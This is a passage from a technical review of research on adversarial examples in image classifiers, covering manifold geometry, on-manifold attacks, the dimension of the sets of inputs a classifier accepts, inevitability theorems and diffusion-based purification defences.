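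The CIFAR-10 result fits the clinging phase, but an average distance can't show whether the boundary has dimples. A boundary close to the images also isn't new evidence for the model, because, as Shamir and colleagues point out, it is equivalent to almost every image having an adversarial example nearby. The prediction that the gradient should be roughly perpendicular to the manifold is more informative.

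They first tested this on artificial data with a known manifold. They drew random codes of 128 numbers, divided the code space into two classes with a flat boundary, and expanded each code to 3,072 values. They then took one PGD step and divided its length by the length of its on-manifold part. A random direction would give a ratio of about 4.9. The ratio was 33 when the expansion used trigonometric functions and 18 when it used polynomials, so these perturbations were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be.

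When the expansion was linear, the ratio was 1.0001, and the perturbation was almost entirely on-manifold. Shamir and colleagues expected this, since dimples offer no advantage when a flat boundary lies within flat data. The result is in tension with Melamed and colleagues' theorem about leftover random weights, because both can hold only if the learned part of the gradient was about 70 times longer than the leftover part. The artificial data therefore support the model when the manifold is curved, but it is unknown whether the manifold of photographs curves in a similar way.

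### Natural images compared with chance

For natural images, Shamir and colleagues ran full PGD attacks under an L2 limit and used autoencoders to estimate the manifold's tangent planes. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on airplanes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. The norm ratio is again the perturbation's length divided by the length of its on-manifold part, so a higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

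| Dataset | Code length k | Norm ratio, adversarial | Norm ratio, random | On-manifold share of length, adversarial | On-manifold share of length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 3.68 | 7 | 27% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 18% | 20% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 18% | 15% |

The perturbations make angles of about 74, 80 and 80 degrees with the estimated tangent planes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so "roughly perpendicular" is a fair description. But random directions would make angles of 82, 78 and 81 degrees. The perturbations are slightly closer to perpendicular than random directions on CIFAR-10, but further from perpendicular on MNIST and ImageNet.

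Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can already separate the digits, which makes it similar to their linear artificial data. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the ImageNet results.

They also found that the on-manifold part of the perturbations accounted for 8% of the change in the network's output on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. In another experiment, they ran PGD with every step projected onto the tangent plane, and again with every step projected off it. To change the label, the on-manifold attack had to go 3.64, 6.23 and 5.70 times as far as an unrestricted attack on the three datasets respectively, while the off-manifold attack had to go only 1.03, 1.01 and 1.02 times as far.

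The norm ratio predicts nearly all of these results, so they are less independent than they look. Suppose that the network's output is close to linear over such short distances and that the perturbation follows the gradient. If the norm ratio is R, the on-manifold part has 1/R of the perturbation's length. The gradient along the manifold is also 1/R as steep as the full gradient, so the on-manifold part supplies 1/R² of the effect. To have the same effect as the original perturbation, an attack confined to the plane has to go R times as far, and one confined to the normal directions 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as far.

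| Dataset | On-manifold share of effect, measured (predicted) | On-manifold distance, measured (predicted) | Off-manifold distance, measured (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8% (7%) | 364% (368%) | 103% (104%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4% (3%) | 623% (559%) | 101% (102%) |
| ImageNet | 2% (3%) | 570% (550%) | 102% (102%) |

The three sets of measurements are therefore almost one measurement reported in three ways. Their agreement is good evidence that the networks are nearly linear over these distances. But if the norm ratio isn't unusual, the effects and distances aren't either.

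Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, provide a direct baseline for the distances. They ran PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers but allowed changes only within a randomly chosen subspace V of the input space X. Under an L2 limit ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on

ε · √(dim V / dim X).

A linear classifier behaves in the same way, because projecting its weight vector onto a random subspace V keeps about √(dim V / dim X) of the vector's length. Under an L-infinity limit, the factor is dim V / dim X. An attacker who can change only a random 4% of the pixel values therefore needs a limit about 25 times as large as an attacker who can change all of them.

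By the L2 formula, random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as Shamir and colleagues' tangent planes would require perturbations about 7, 4.9 and 6.5 times as long as unrestricted ones. The on-manifold attacks required perturbations 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 times as long. We would expect most of this extra distance from having so few directions to search. On MNIST and ImageNet, errors were easier to find on the estimated manifold than in a random subspace of the same size.

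### A surface further away than the attack

All these measurements also depend on the autoencoder's surface being close to the real images. Shamir and colleagues give the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction, which readers can compare with the size of the attacks.

| Dataset | Distance from image to reconstruction | Limit for unrestricted PGD | Average distance to an error |
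|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.88 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | 38.8 | 2 | 0.149 |

In every case, the image is further from its reconstruction than the largest perturbation the attack was allowed to make. On ImageNet, the reconstruction is about 260 times as far from the image as the nearest error found. "On-manifold" in these experiments therefore means parallel to a surface some distance from the image.

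The paper's figures for reconstruction error don't quite agree. It also gives mean squared errors of 0.00003 for MNIST, 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 for ImageNet. If these are averages per pixel value, the distances should be only about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. That would remove the problem for MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reconstructions would still be further from the original images than the nearest errors are.

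Even when the reconstruction is far from the real image, its tangent plane may be useful if the surface curves gently, because it may be nearly parallel to the plane at the real image. However, the two images probably differ largely in fine detail, since Shamir and colleagues say that image compression works mainly by removing high spatial frequencies. A realistic change to the texture of fur could then count as off-manifold because the autoencoder can't reproduce fur.

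Shamir and colleagues worry about the opposite error. Their codes may have more dimensions than the manifold, which would add false directions to the tangent plane and make the measured ratio too low. Both errors could be present, and we can't tell from these experiments which is larger.

The pictures suggest that the estimated tangent planes capture real structure in the images. Shamir and colleagues amplified the on-manifold part of a perturbation that made a classifier read an 8 as a 2, and found that it was erasing the strokes that close the 8's loops. For an airplane misclassified as a ship, the on-manifold part was turning the grass blue. When they confined the whole attack to the tangent plane, it turned a 7 into what people would read as a 9. By Stutz and colleagues' definition, that isn't an adversarial example, because the correct label has changed.

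On ImageNet, by contrast, on-manifold attacks needed an average L2 norm of only 0.849. Spread over 150,528 values, this is about 0.002 per value, or half the smallest step in an ordinary image file, so the changes were invisible. Even by Shamir and colleagues' estimate of the manifold, a standard ImageNet classifier made errors on points very close to the original images in directions parallel to the manifold.

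### Attacks along the estimated manifold

Xiao and colleagues looked for such errors in two ways. One was a latent-space attack like Stutz and colleagues'. Its generators take the class label as an input, which is meant to keep the correct label fixed. The table shows classifiers' accuracy under this attack and under ordinary PGD. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | PGD | Latent-space attack |
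|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 67.3% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 50.9% | 27.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

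Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger against both standard and adversarially trained classifiers. The difference is large on every dataset for adversarially trained classifiers, but the evidence is mixed for standard ones, because PGD was slightly stronger on MNIST and ImageNet.

The limits on the two attacks were also in different units. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The latent-space attack could change the generator's code by up to 1, 0.1 and 0.02 respectively. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the code can change the image a lot. Adversarial training prepared the classifiers only for changes within the pixel limit, so it isn't surprising that they failed on larger ones.

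Decoding an image's code with the generator changes the image even without an attack, but the table compares the attacked reconstructions with original photographs, not with unattacked reconstructions. The generator blurred its output on CIFAR-10, so some of the errors there may come from the blur rather than the attack.

Their other attack avoids both problems. It starts from the real image, limits the L2 norm of the change in pixels, and allows changes only along certain principal components of the image's class. Xiao and colleagues compared the components with the most variance, which they treat as on-manifold, with an equal number of components with the least variance. A standard CIFAR-10 classifier was 12% accurate when the attack was limited to the top 500 components and 22% accurate when it was limited to the bottom 500. Unrestricted PGD reduced its accuracy to 5%.

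Against an adversarially trained classifier, the two accuracies were 58.7% and 66.4% with 1,000 components each. In the text, Xiao and colleagues assign the lower figure to the bottom components, but their conclusion requires the reverse, so they probably swapped the labels. More seriously, they report a higher accuracy, 73.2%, under unrestricted PGD, even though an unrestricted attack can make every change that a restricted one can. Either the limits were different or the unrestricted search missed many errors. The result for the standard classifier doesn't have this problem and is better evidence.

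Their theory concerns two classes with normally distributed data. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density it assigns to an input, and the attacker pays a price L per unit of squared length. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. They prove that an attack confined to the first q components raises the average loss by an amount between the orders of

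(λ_q L)⁻² and q(λ_q L)⁻².

The smallest variance among the directions the attacker can use determines the bound, because moving a given distance in a direction where the data hardly vary makes an input much less probable. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, they have no variance in some directions, so an unrestricted attack raises the loss to infinity, while an on-manifold attack raises it by a finite amount.

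The infinite loss means only that the model assigns zero density to the input, not that it misclassifies the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show which attack causes more errors, although it seems to imply that off-manifold attacks are stronger, the opposite of the experimental conclusion.

The theory is more useful for explaining why adversarially trained classifiers remain vulnerable on the manifold. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in this model, adversarial training multiplies the learned variance in a direction by

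1/2 + 1/(λL) + √(1/(λL) + 1/4).

The learned variance becomes 2.6 times as large when λL is 1, but grows by only 2% when λL is 100. Training against regular attacks therefore mostly prepares the model for changes in directions where real data hardly vary.

### Why the two groups disagree

The latent-space results don't contradict Shamir and colleagues, because the latent-space limit allowed larger changes in pixels. A larger change can cause more errors even if the nearest error lies in another direction.

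The principal-component results are a closer comparison, but the two groups kept very different numbers of dimensions. Shamir and colleagues' tangent plane for CIFAR-10 had 128 dimensions, or 4% of the total, while Xiao and colleagues' smallest subspace had 500, or 16%. Godfrey and colleagues found that success falls sharply only when the attacker has less than about 10% of the dimensions. By their formula, an attack restricted to 500 random dimensions would require a perturbation only 2.5 times as long as an unrestricted one, compared with 4.9 times for 128. An attack with 500 dimensions would therefore often succeed even if those dimensions were unrelated to the manifold.

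Some of the top 500 components are also probably off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 components account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. By that standard, more than half of the top 500 are off-manifold directions.

The groups also asked different questions. Shamir and colleagues compared a few on-manifold directions with all the remaining ones and asked which set led to the nearest error, a comparison that greatly favors the larger set. Xiao and colleagues gave both sets the same number of directions and asked which attack succeeded more often within a fixed limit, which comes closer to measuring the classifier's vulnerability per direction.

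We can also use Shamir and colleagues' norm ratios to answer the second question. Dividing the on-manifold share of the perturbation's squared length by the share expected by chance shows how strongly the attack used an average on-manifold direction, compared with an average of 1 over all directions. The result is 3.6 for MNIST, 1.4 for ImageNet and 0.77 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST and ImageNet results support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that on-manifold directions are individually more vulnerable than average, but the CIFAR-10 result does not.

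The CIFAR-10 results still partly conflict, since Xiao and colleagues found the top components more vulnerable there. However, they compared the top 500 with the bottom 500 and left out the 2,072 in between. If the middle components are the most vulnerable, the top components can be more vulnerable than the bottom ones even though the off-manifold directions as a whole are more vulnerable than average.

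For standard classifiers, the nearest error is usually off the estimated manifold, mainly because far more directions lead off it than along it. For adversarially trained classifiers, larger changes along the manifold still cause many errors, but the experiments don't show how much of this is due to the direction of the changes and how much to their size.

### Diffusion models as the estimated manifold

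More recent work often uses diffusion models to estimate the manifold. These models learn the score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. Adding noise spreads the data into a thick layer around the manifold. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how the density in this layer changes quickly in directions normal to the manifold and slowly in tangent directions.

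*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) separates tangent directions from normal ones using the Jacobian of the score, a matrix that records how the score changes as the image changes. Directions with small eigenvalues are tangent, and those with large eigenvalues are normal. To find a tangent direction, the method searches for a step of fixed length that changes the score as little as possible.

Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold and don't vary off it. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variances become 1.01 and 0.01. For normally distributed data, the sizes of the eigenvalues are the reciprocals of these variances, about 1 and 100, so the two kinds of direction are easy to tell apart.

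Real images also vary slightly in some directions, and whether these directions look normal or tangent depends on the noise. At this noise level, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.05 has an eigenvalue of 80, so it looks normal. If we reduce the noise to 0.01, its eigenvalue is about 385 while that of a truly normal direction is 10,000, so it looks tangent. Choosing the noise level therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing the length of an autoencoder's code.

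Reducing the noise to zero doesn't solve this. *Be Tangential to Manifold* notes that at zero noise the score is usually poorly trained outside the manifold. This is a particular problem for adversarial perturbations, which are small and may move images into that region.

*Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) defines the manifold at each noise level as the set of points whose density is at least some threshold, rather than as a thin surface, because the distribution of noisy images has positive density everywhere. This definition applies to any input, but it gives the manifold as many dimensions as the input space, and whether a slightly perturbed image of a panda is on the manifold depends on the threshold.

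Diffusion models can also produce the attacks. *NatADiff* (2025) guides one towards images that combine features of the true class and another class. These images fooled the attacked classifier about as often as the best existing attacks and transferred far better to other classifiers. PGD was among the attacks that transferred worst. Adversarial training gave no meaningful protection against NatADiff, much as Xiao and colleagues found for their latent-space attack. But the images don't have to stay within a small pixel distance of an original, and adding features of another class may make the correct label less clear.

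*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) keeps the usual size limit and tries to improve transfer by pulling each perturbed image back towards the manifold. It argues that the off-manifold parts of a perturbation depend on quirks of the model used to find it, so they fail on other models. Chen and Liu's theory instead attributes transfer to off-manifold errors that models share. The experiments can't show which view is right, because the method approximates the pull towards the manifold by resizing the image or reducing its number of colour levels. Both operations remove fine detail, which may transfer poorly whether or not it lies off the manifold.

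## How much of input space a classifier accepts as one class

In the experiments so far, researchers start from one image and look for a nearby input that the network misclassifies. Another approach is to measure the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, including inputs that don't look like anything recognizable. If the inputs classified as "cat" fill most of the space, every picture of a dog must be close to some of them.

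### Measuring the accepted set

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed this as the explanation for adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives class c at input x. Despite its name, this set isn't a thin surface. A network's output changes continuously, so if it accepts one input with 95% confidence, it also accepts a small ball of inputs around it. Strictly speaking, the accepted set therefore has all D dimensions. The useful question is how many directions a sample of accepted inputs varies in appreciably.

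Salvatore and colleagues started each sample from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and followed the gradient of ln p(c | x) upwards until the confidence passed 0.9. This procedure resembles PGD, but its only limit is the valid pixel range. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the sample's principal directions:

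(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is only about 1.2, because the first direction has most of the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ^(−d) of samples. For μ = 2, this fraction is one half on a line and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Like other nearest-neighbour estimates, this one is too low in high dimensions, so the paper treats its large values as lower bounds.

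| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, accepted inputs | Participation ratio, natural images | Nearest-neighbour estimate, accepted inputs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 | at least 412 | about 22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
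| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

OpenAI's CLIP model scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Salvatore and colleagues accepted only images that scored at least 0.6, although real photographs score about 0.3 against a simple caption and white noise scores about 0.25. The accepted images looked like noise. The set of accepted images had about the same dimension for a prompt of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so the measurement doesn't depend on whether the prompt describes anything.

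Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the comparison is uneven, because the network's set includes everything it accepts, while the human figure comes from photographs alone. People would also accept a photograph of a cat with some static added, and static varies in every direction of input space.

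### More robust networks and a toy model

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, which here could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional accepted sets, and the participation ratio fell to about 250 for the most robust. The trend was similar on ImageNet.

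The participation ratio also differed between classes within a network. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples looked like noise. In one with 71%, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples of these animals were recognisable. These recognisable samples are probably the most striking result in the paper, because the search started from noise and aimed only to raise the network's confidence.

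A toy model connects dimension with distance. It treats the accepted set as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Two random points differ by 1/6 in squared distance per coordinate, on average. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the point has to cover this whole difference. In the other d directions, it is about √(d/6) from the centre and only has to cover the part beyond R.

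The paper draws the half-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. At full dimension the first term disappears and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. The paper reports about 50 there, probably because its simulation uses the real ellipsoid, whereas the formula replaces it with a sphere.

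The accepted set has to be large as well as full-dimensional to produce this drop, since a full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would be at a squared distance of 468. Even a squared distance of 11 is a length of 3.3, whereas a perturbation of up to 8/255 per value has a length of at most 1.7. The toy model shows why a large, full-dimensional set is closer than a thin one, but not why real adversarial perturbations are so small.

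### What the starting noise contributes

The random noise that begins each search already varies equally in all D directions. For N samples of unaltered noise, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this comes to 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues report for their standard networks. Their figure for full-size CLIP is about 3% higher than the formula gives. The method would therefore have given nearly the same answers if the gradient steps had left the noise unchanged.

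This is expected, because a fragile network accepts the noise after a very small change. If every CIFAR-sized sample moved a distance of 1 along the same line, half in each direction, the participation ratio would still be about 2,900. If the searches had started from plain coloured squares, which vary in only three ways, the ratio would be about 3 for any network that accepts them after a small enough change. For fragile networks, the measured dimension therefore mostly reflects the starting points and adds little to the finding that the distance is short.

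A long search doesn't force the dimension down in the same way. With a linear score, every sample would move in the same direction, which would shift their average but leave most of their variation intact. The low values for robust networks therefore indicate that searches on those networks converge on shared patterns, but they don't show that the accepted set is thin. Even if samples kept all their original noise, adding a change with a squared length of 100, spread over ten shared directions, would lower the participation ratio to about 120.

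Adversarial training directly increases the distance to the boundary, so most theories would predict a correlation between robustness and this measure of dimension. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. Training networks to reduce it and checking whether robust accuracy rises would be a much better test of whether dimension is the cause.

In one control in the paper's appendices, the searches for the "truck" class start from photographs, and the distances are close to those from noise but slightly shorter. This supports the claim about distance, but the appendix gives no dimension estimates for those searches. Another control shows that the variances for fragile networks cluster around 0.1, compared with 0.083 in every direction for uniform noise. Estimates with different numbers of samples show that the CIFAR-10 participation ratios have levelled off by a million samples,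 which rules out a shortage of data but not an effect of the starting noise.

An earlier method that doesn't start from noise gives better evidence that the accepted sets are large. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image of one class and searched a random slice of input space through it for inputs that the network assigned to another class. A random slice generally meets a flat surface only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the input space, so the smallest slice that works gives an estimate of the set's dimension. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach 50% confidence in any class, which implies a dimension above 3,000 in an input space of 3,072.

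This measure isn't independent of distance either. It depends on how wide the set appears from the starting image, so a full-dimensional ball whose centre is ten radii away would count as only about 31-dimensional. The trend with robustness was also the opposite, as networks with higher-dimensional sets were more accurate and more robust to random noise, blur and other corruptions. The two trends could both be right, since robustness to corruptions is different from robustness to attacks, but lower dimension can't mean greater robustness in general.

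Fort and colleagues also illustrate how uncertain estimates of the dimension of natural images are. For single CIFAR-10 classes, they report that 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, that the participation ratio is 260, and that their own measure of effective dimension is 4.5. The first two results are inconsistent, because if 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most 121.

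*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* also tested random combinations of the first 50 adversarial directions it found around each CIFAR-10 test image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with the number of dimensions, so the errors near an image aren't isolated. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. The test covers only 50 of the 3,072 input dimensions, but it doesn't depend on starting from noise.

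### Does high dimension make adversarial examples inevitable?

Several theorems go further and conclude that no classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem for concentric spheres is one of them, for classifiers that make any errors at all. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version for the cube of possible images that covers even perfect classifiers. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

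1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a limit on how compact a shape can be. In a high-dimensional cube, if a set fills half the volume, nearly all of the rest lies within a short distance of it. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of its members would be within a distance of 1 of a point with another label. For comparison, two random CIFAR-sized images are about 22.6 apart.

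Real classes aren't spread evenly. If a class fitted into a cube with half the side length, U would be at least 2^3072, and the bound would be uninformative until ε reached about 26. For data exactly on a thin manifold, U is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first thickening the manifold with random noise, but the result then applies to noisy images.

They also prove that enlarging MNIST digits lengthens the L2 perturbations the best possible classifier can tolerate in proportion to the images, as Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits suggested for linear classifiers. If each pixel becomes a b by b block of identical pixels, the images and the tolerable perturbations both become exactly b times as long. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56, although both have about the same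 number of inputs. They attribute the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the conclusion of such theorems a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a version that needs no assumption about how real images are distributed, because it applies an isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian noise that researchers can add themselves. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, and the noise has standard deviation σ, at least half of the copies are within σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, that distance is 0.23, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10. As on the spheres, a small error rate is enough to put an error close to most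 points.

Adversarial examples may not depend on training data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that untrained convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any width and any fixed number of layers.

### Changing the resolution but not the content

MNIST and ImageNet differ in subject matter as well as number of pixels. To separate the two, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution images to squares with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to match to their generator. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures and four training or defence methods at each resolution.

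For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at each resolution. Each L2 length is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of pixel values.

| Images | Mean squared change at 64 pixels (millionths) | At 400 pixels | L2 length at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels |
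|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 316 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 71 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per pixel value fell by factors of 15, 6 and 23, so the larger images needed much fainter perturbations. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension rises. But the total length of the perturbation rose in all three cases. It shrank only relative to the images, whose own length grew by a factor of about 6.25. For some undefended networks, the total length fell too. A standard ResNet-50 on the AI-generated images needed a perturbation of length 0.29 at the lowest resolution and 0.16 at the highest.

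At 400 pixels, the average targeted perturbation, which forces a particular wrong label, was only 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' account, in which every image is near inputs that the classifier accepts as each class.

The inevitability theorems don't explain the trend, because the classes became more concentrated as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' bound, whose exponent Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected to the form given above, falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The volume estimates are rough because each seed class had only 300 original images and the rest were altered copies. Pal,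 Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that robust classifiers can exist if classes are concentrated and far enough apart, but nobody has a practical way to check the separation for real images.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of dimension, because shrinking an image also removes fine detail that a classifier might rely on. The CLIP-based classifiers resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so their encoder always had the same number of inputs. On food images, the change needed to fool the undefended version still fell by a factor of 6.5 from the lowest resolution to the highest, so the size of the network's input can't be the whole cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect is due to high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

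## What projection and retraining reveal

If a perturbation fools a classifier only because it moves the picture off the data manifold, projecting the picture back onto the manifold should restore the right answer. If the perturbation is only a quirk of one network, a second network trained on perturbed pictures should learn nothing from the perturbations that helps it classify clean pictures. Researchers have tried both projection and retraining, the first mostly hoping to build a defence.

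### Moving the picture back

Projection defences put a generative model in front of the classifier. Meng and Chen's MagNet (2017) passed inputs through an autoencoder, which reproduces pictures like its training data much better than other pictures. Samangouei and colleagues' Defense-GAN (2018) used the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. For each input x, it searched for the code z whose image G(z) was closest to x, then gave the classifier G(z) instead of x. Song and colleagues' PixelDefend (2018) used a model that assigns each picture a probability by predicting each pixel from the ones before it, and adjusted the input to make it more probable.

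The usual name for this approach is adversarial purification. Its attraction is that it should work with any existing classifier and against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The early purifiers nevertheless did worse than adversarial training, especially when the attacker knew about the purifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blamed the generators of the time and replaced them with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

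1. Mix the input x with random noise, giving √α·x + √(1 − α)·noise, where a smaller α means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from that point until the noise is gone.
3. Classify the result.

The noise is meant to drown the perturbation. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and perturbed pictures never move further apart as the noise increases. Too much noise also erases the object, though, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the same trade-off. A second theorem limits how far the purified picture can be from the clean original:

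distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1)·C + a term for the denoising steps.

Here δ is the perturbation, and C is at least √(2d) for a picture with d values. The limit is very loose, so the case for DiffPure depends on experiments. For CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9, the middle term alone is about 26. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has length at most about 55, and a perturbation within the usual L-infinity limit has length at most 3.5.

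Purification with diffusion models looked very effective in 2022. Nie and colleagues reported that its robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was up to 5.4 percentage points higher than that of the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points higher on ImageNet. The advantage was as large as 36 points against types of attack that those networks had not seen in training.

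### Why the claims came down

A purifier can seem robust because the attack on it is weak. To attack the whole system, PGD needs the gradient through the purifier as well as the classifier. Computing it by storing every denoising step takes so much memory that earlier evaluations approximated the gradient or did without it. Nie and colleagues found a way to compute it with a fixed amount of memory, but *DiffAttack* (2023) lists other reasons why standard attacks fail here. Gradients shrink or blow up over many denoising steps, and the random noise changes the result from run to run. An attack designed around these problems succeeded against diffusion purifiers, so part of their measured robustness had come from earlier attacks failing to find errors that existed.

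This has happened to many defences. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes one from a leading security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate, and its accuracy rose when Carlini ran the defenders' own attack. He changed one character in the code so that the search stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Newer purifiers use the input picture to guide the denoising, which makes them harder to evaluate. In late 2024, *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* noted that there were still no basic recommendations for evaluating them. A high score for a purifier therefore means little unless the attack used to test it was strong. Purification has also not ended the problem. In 2026, well after DiffPure, Salvatore and colleagues described neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

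### What a failed purifier refutes

The purifier is itself one or more neural networks, and an attacker can fool it too. Adversarial perturbations are therefore not necessarily on-manifold just because moving the picture back toward the manifold failed to stop them.

Suppose first that the purifier is perfect and always returns the nearest point on the true manifold. If the perturbation has length ε, the returned picture is at most 2ε from the original, by the same reasoning as in the bound on adversarial risk. The attack can then succeed only if the classifier mislabels a realistic picture within 2ε of the original. A successful attack would therefore be good evidence of on-manifold errors.

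A real purifier gives no such guarantee. A small change to its input might make it return a picture of something else, which the classifier then labels correctly. Or it might return a picture slightly off the manifold, where the classifier still makes its old errors. Robust accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but we could partly separate them by comparing the purified versions of the clean and attacked pictures. If they are much more than 2ε apart, the purifier has failed.

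Even a perfect purifier would probably leave many errors. It would remove the off-manifold part of the gradient, so the attacker would have to perturb images along the manifold. On CIFAR-10, attacks along Shamir and colleagues' estimated manifold needed an average L2 length of about 1.9, not much more than the 1.7 that the usual limit allows. Projection onto that manifold would stop the smallest perturbations, but many images would still be misclassified after perturbations close to the usual limit.

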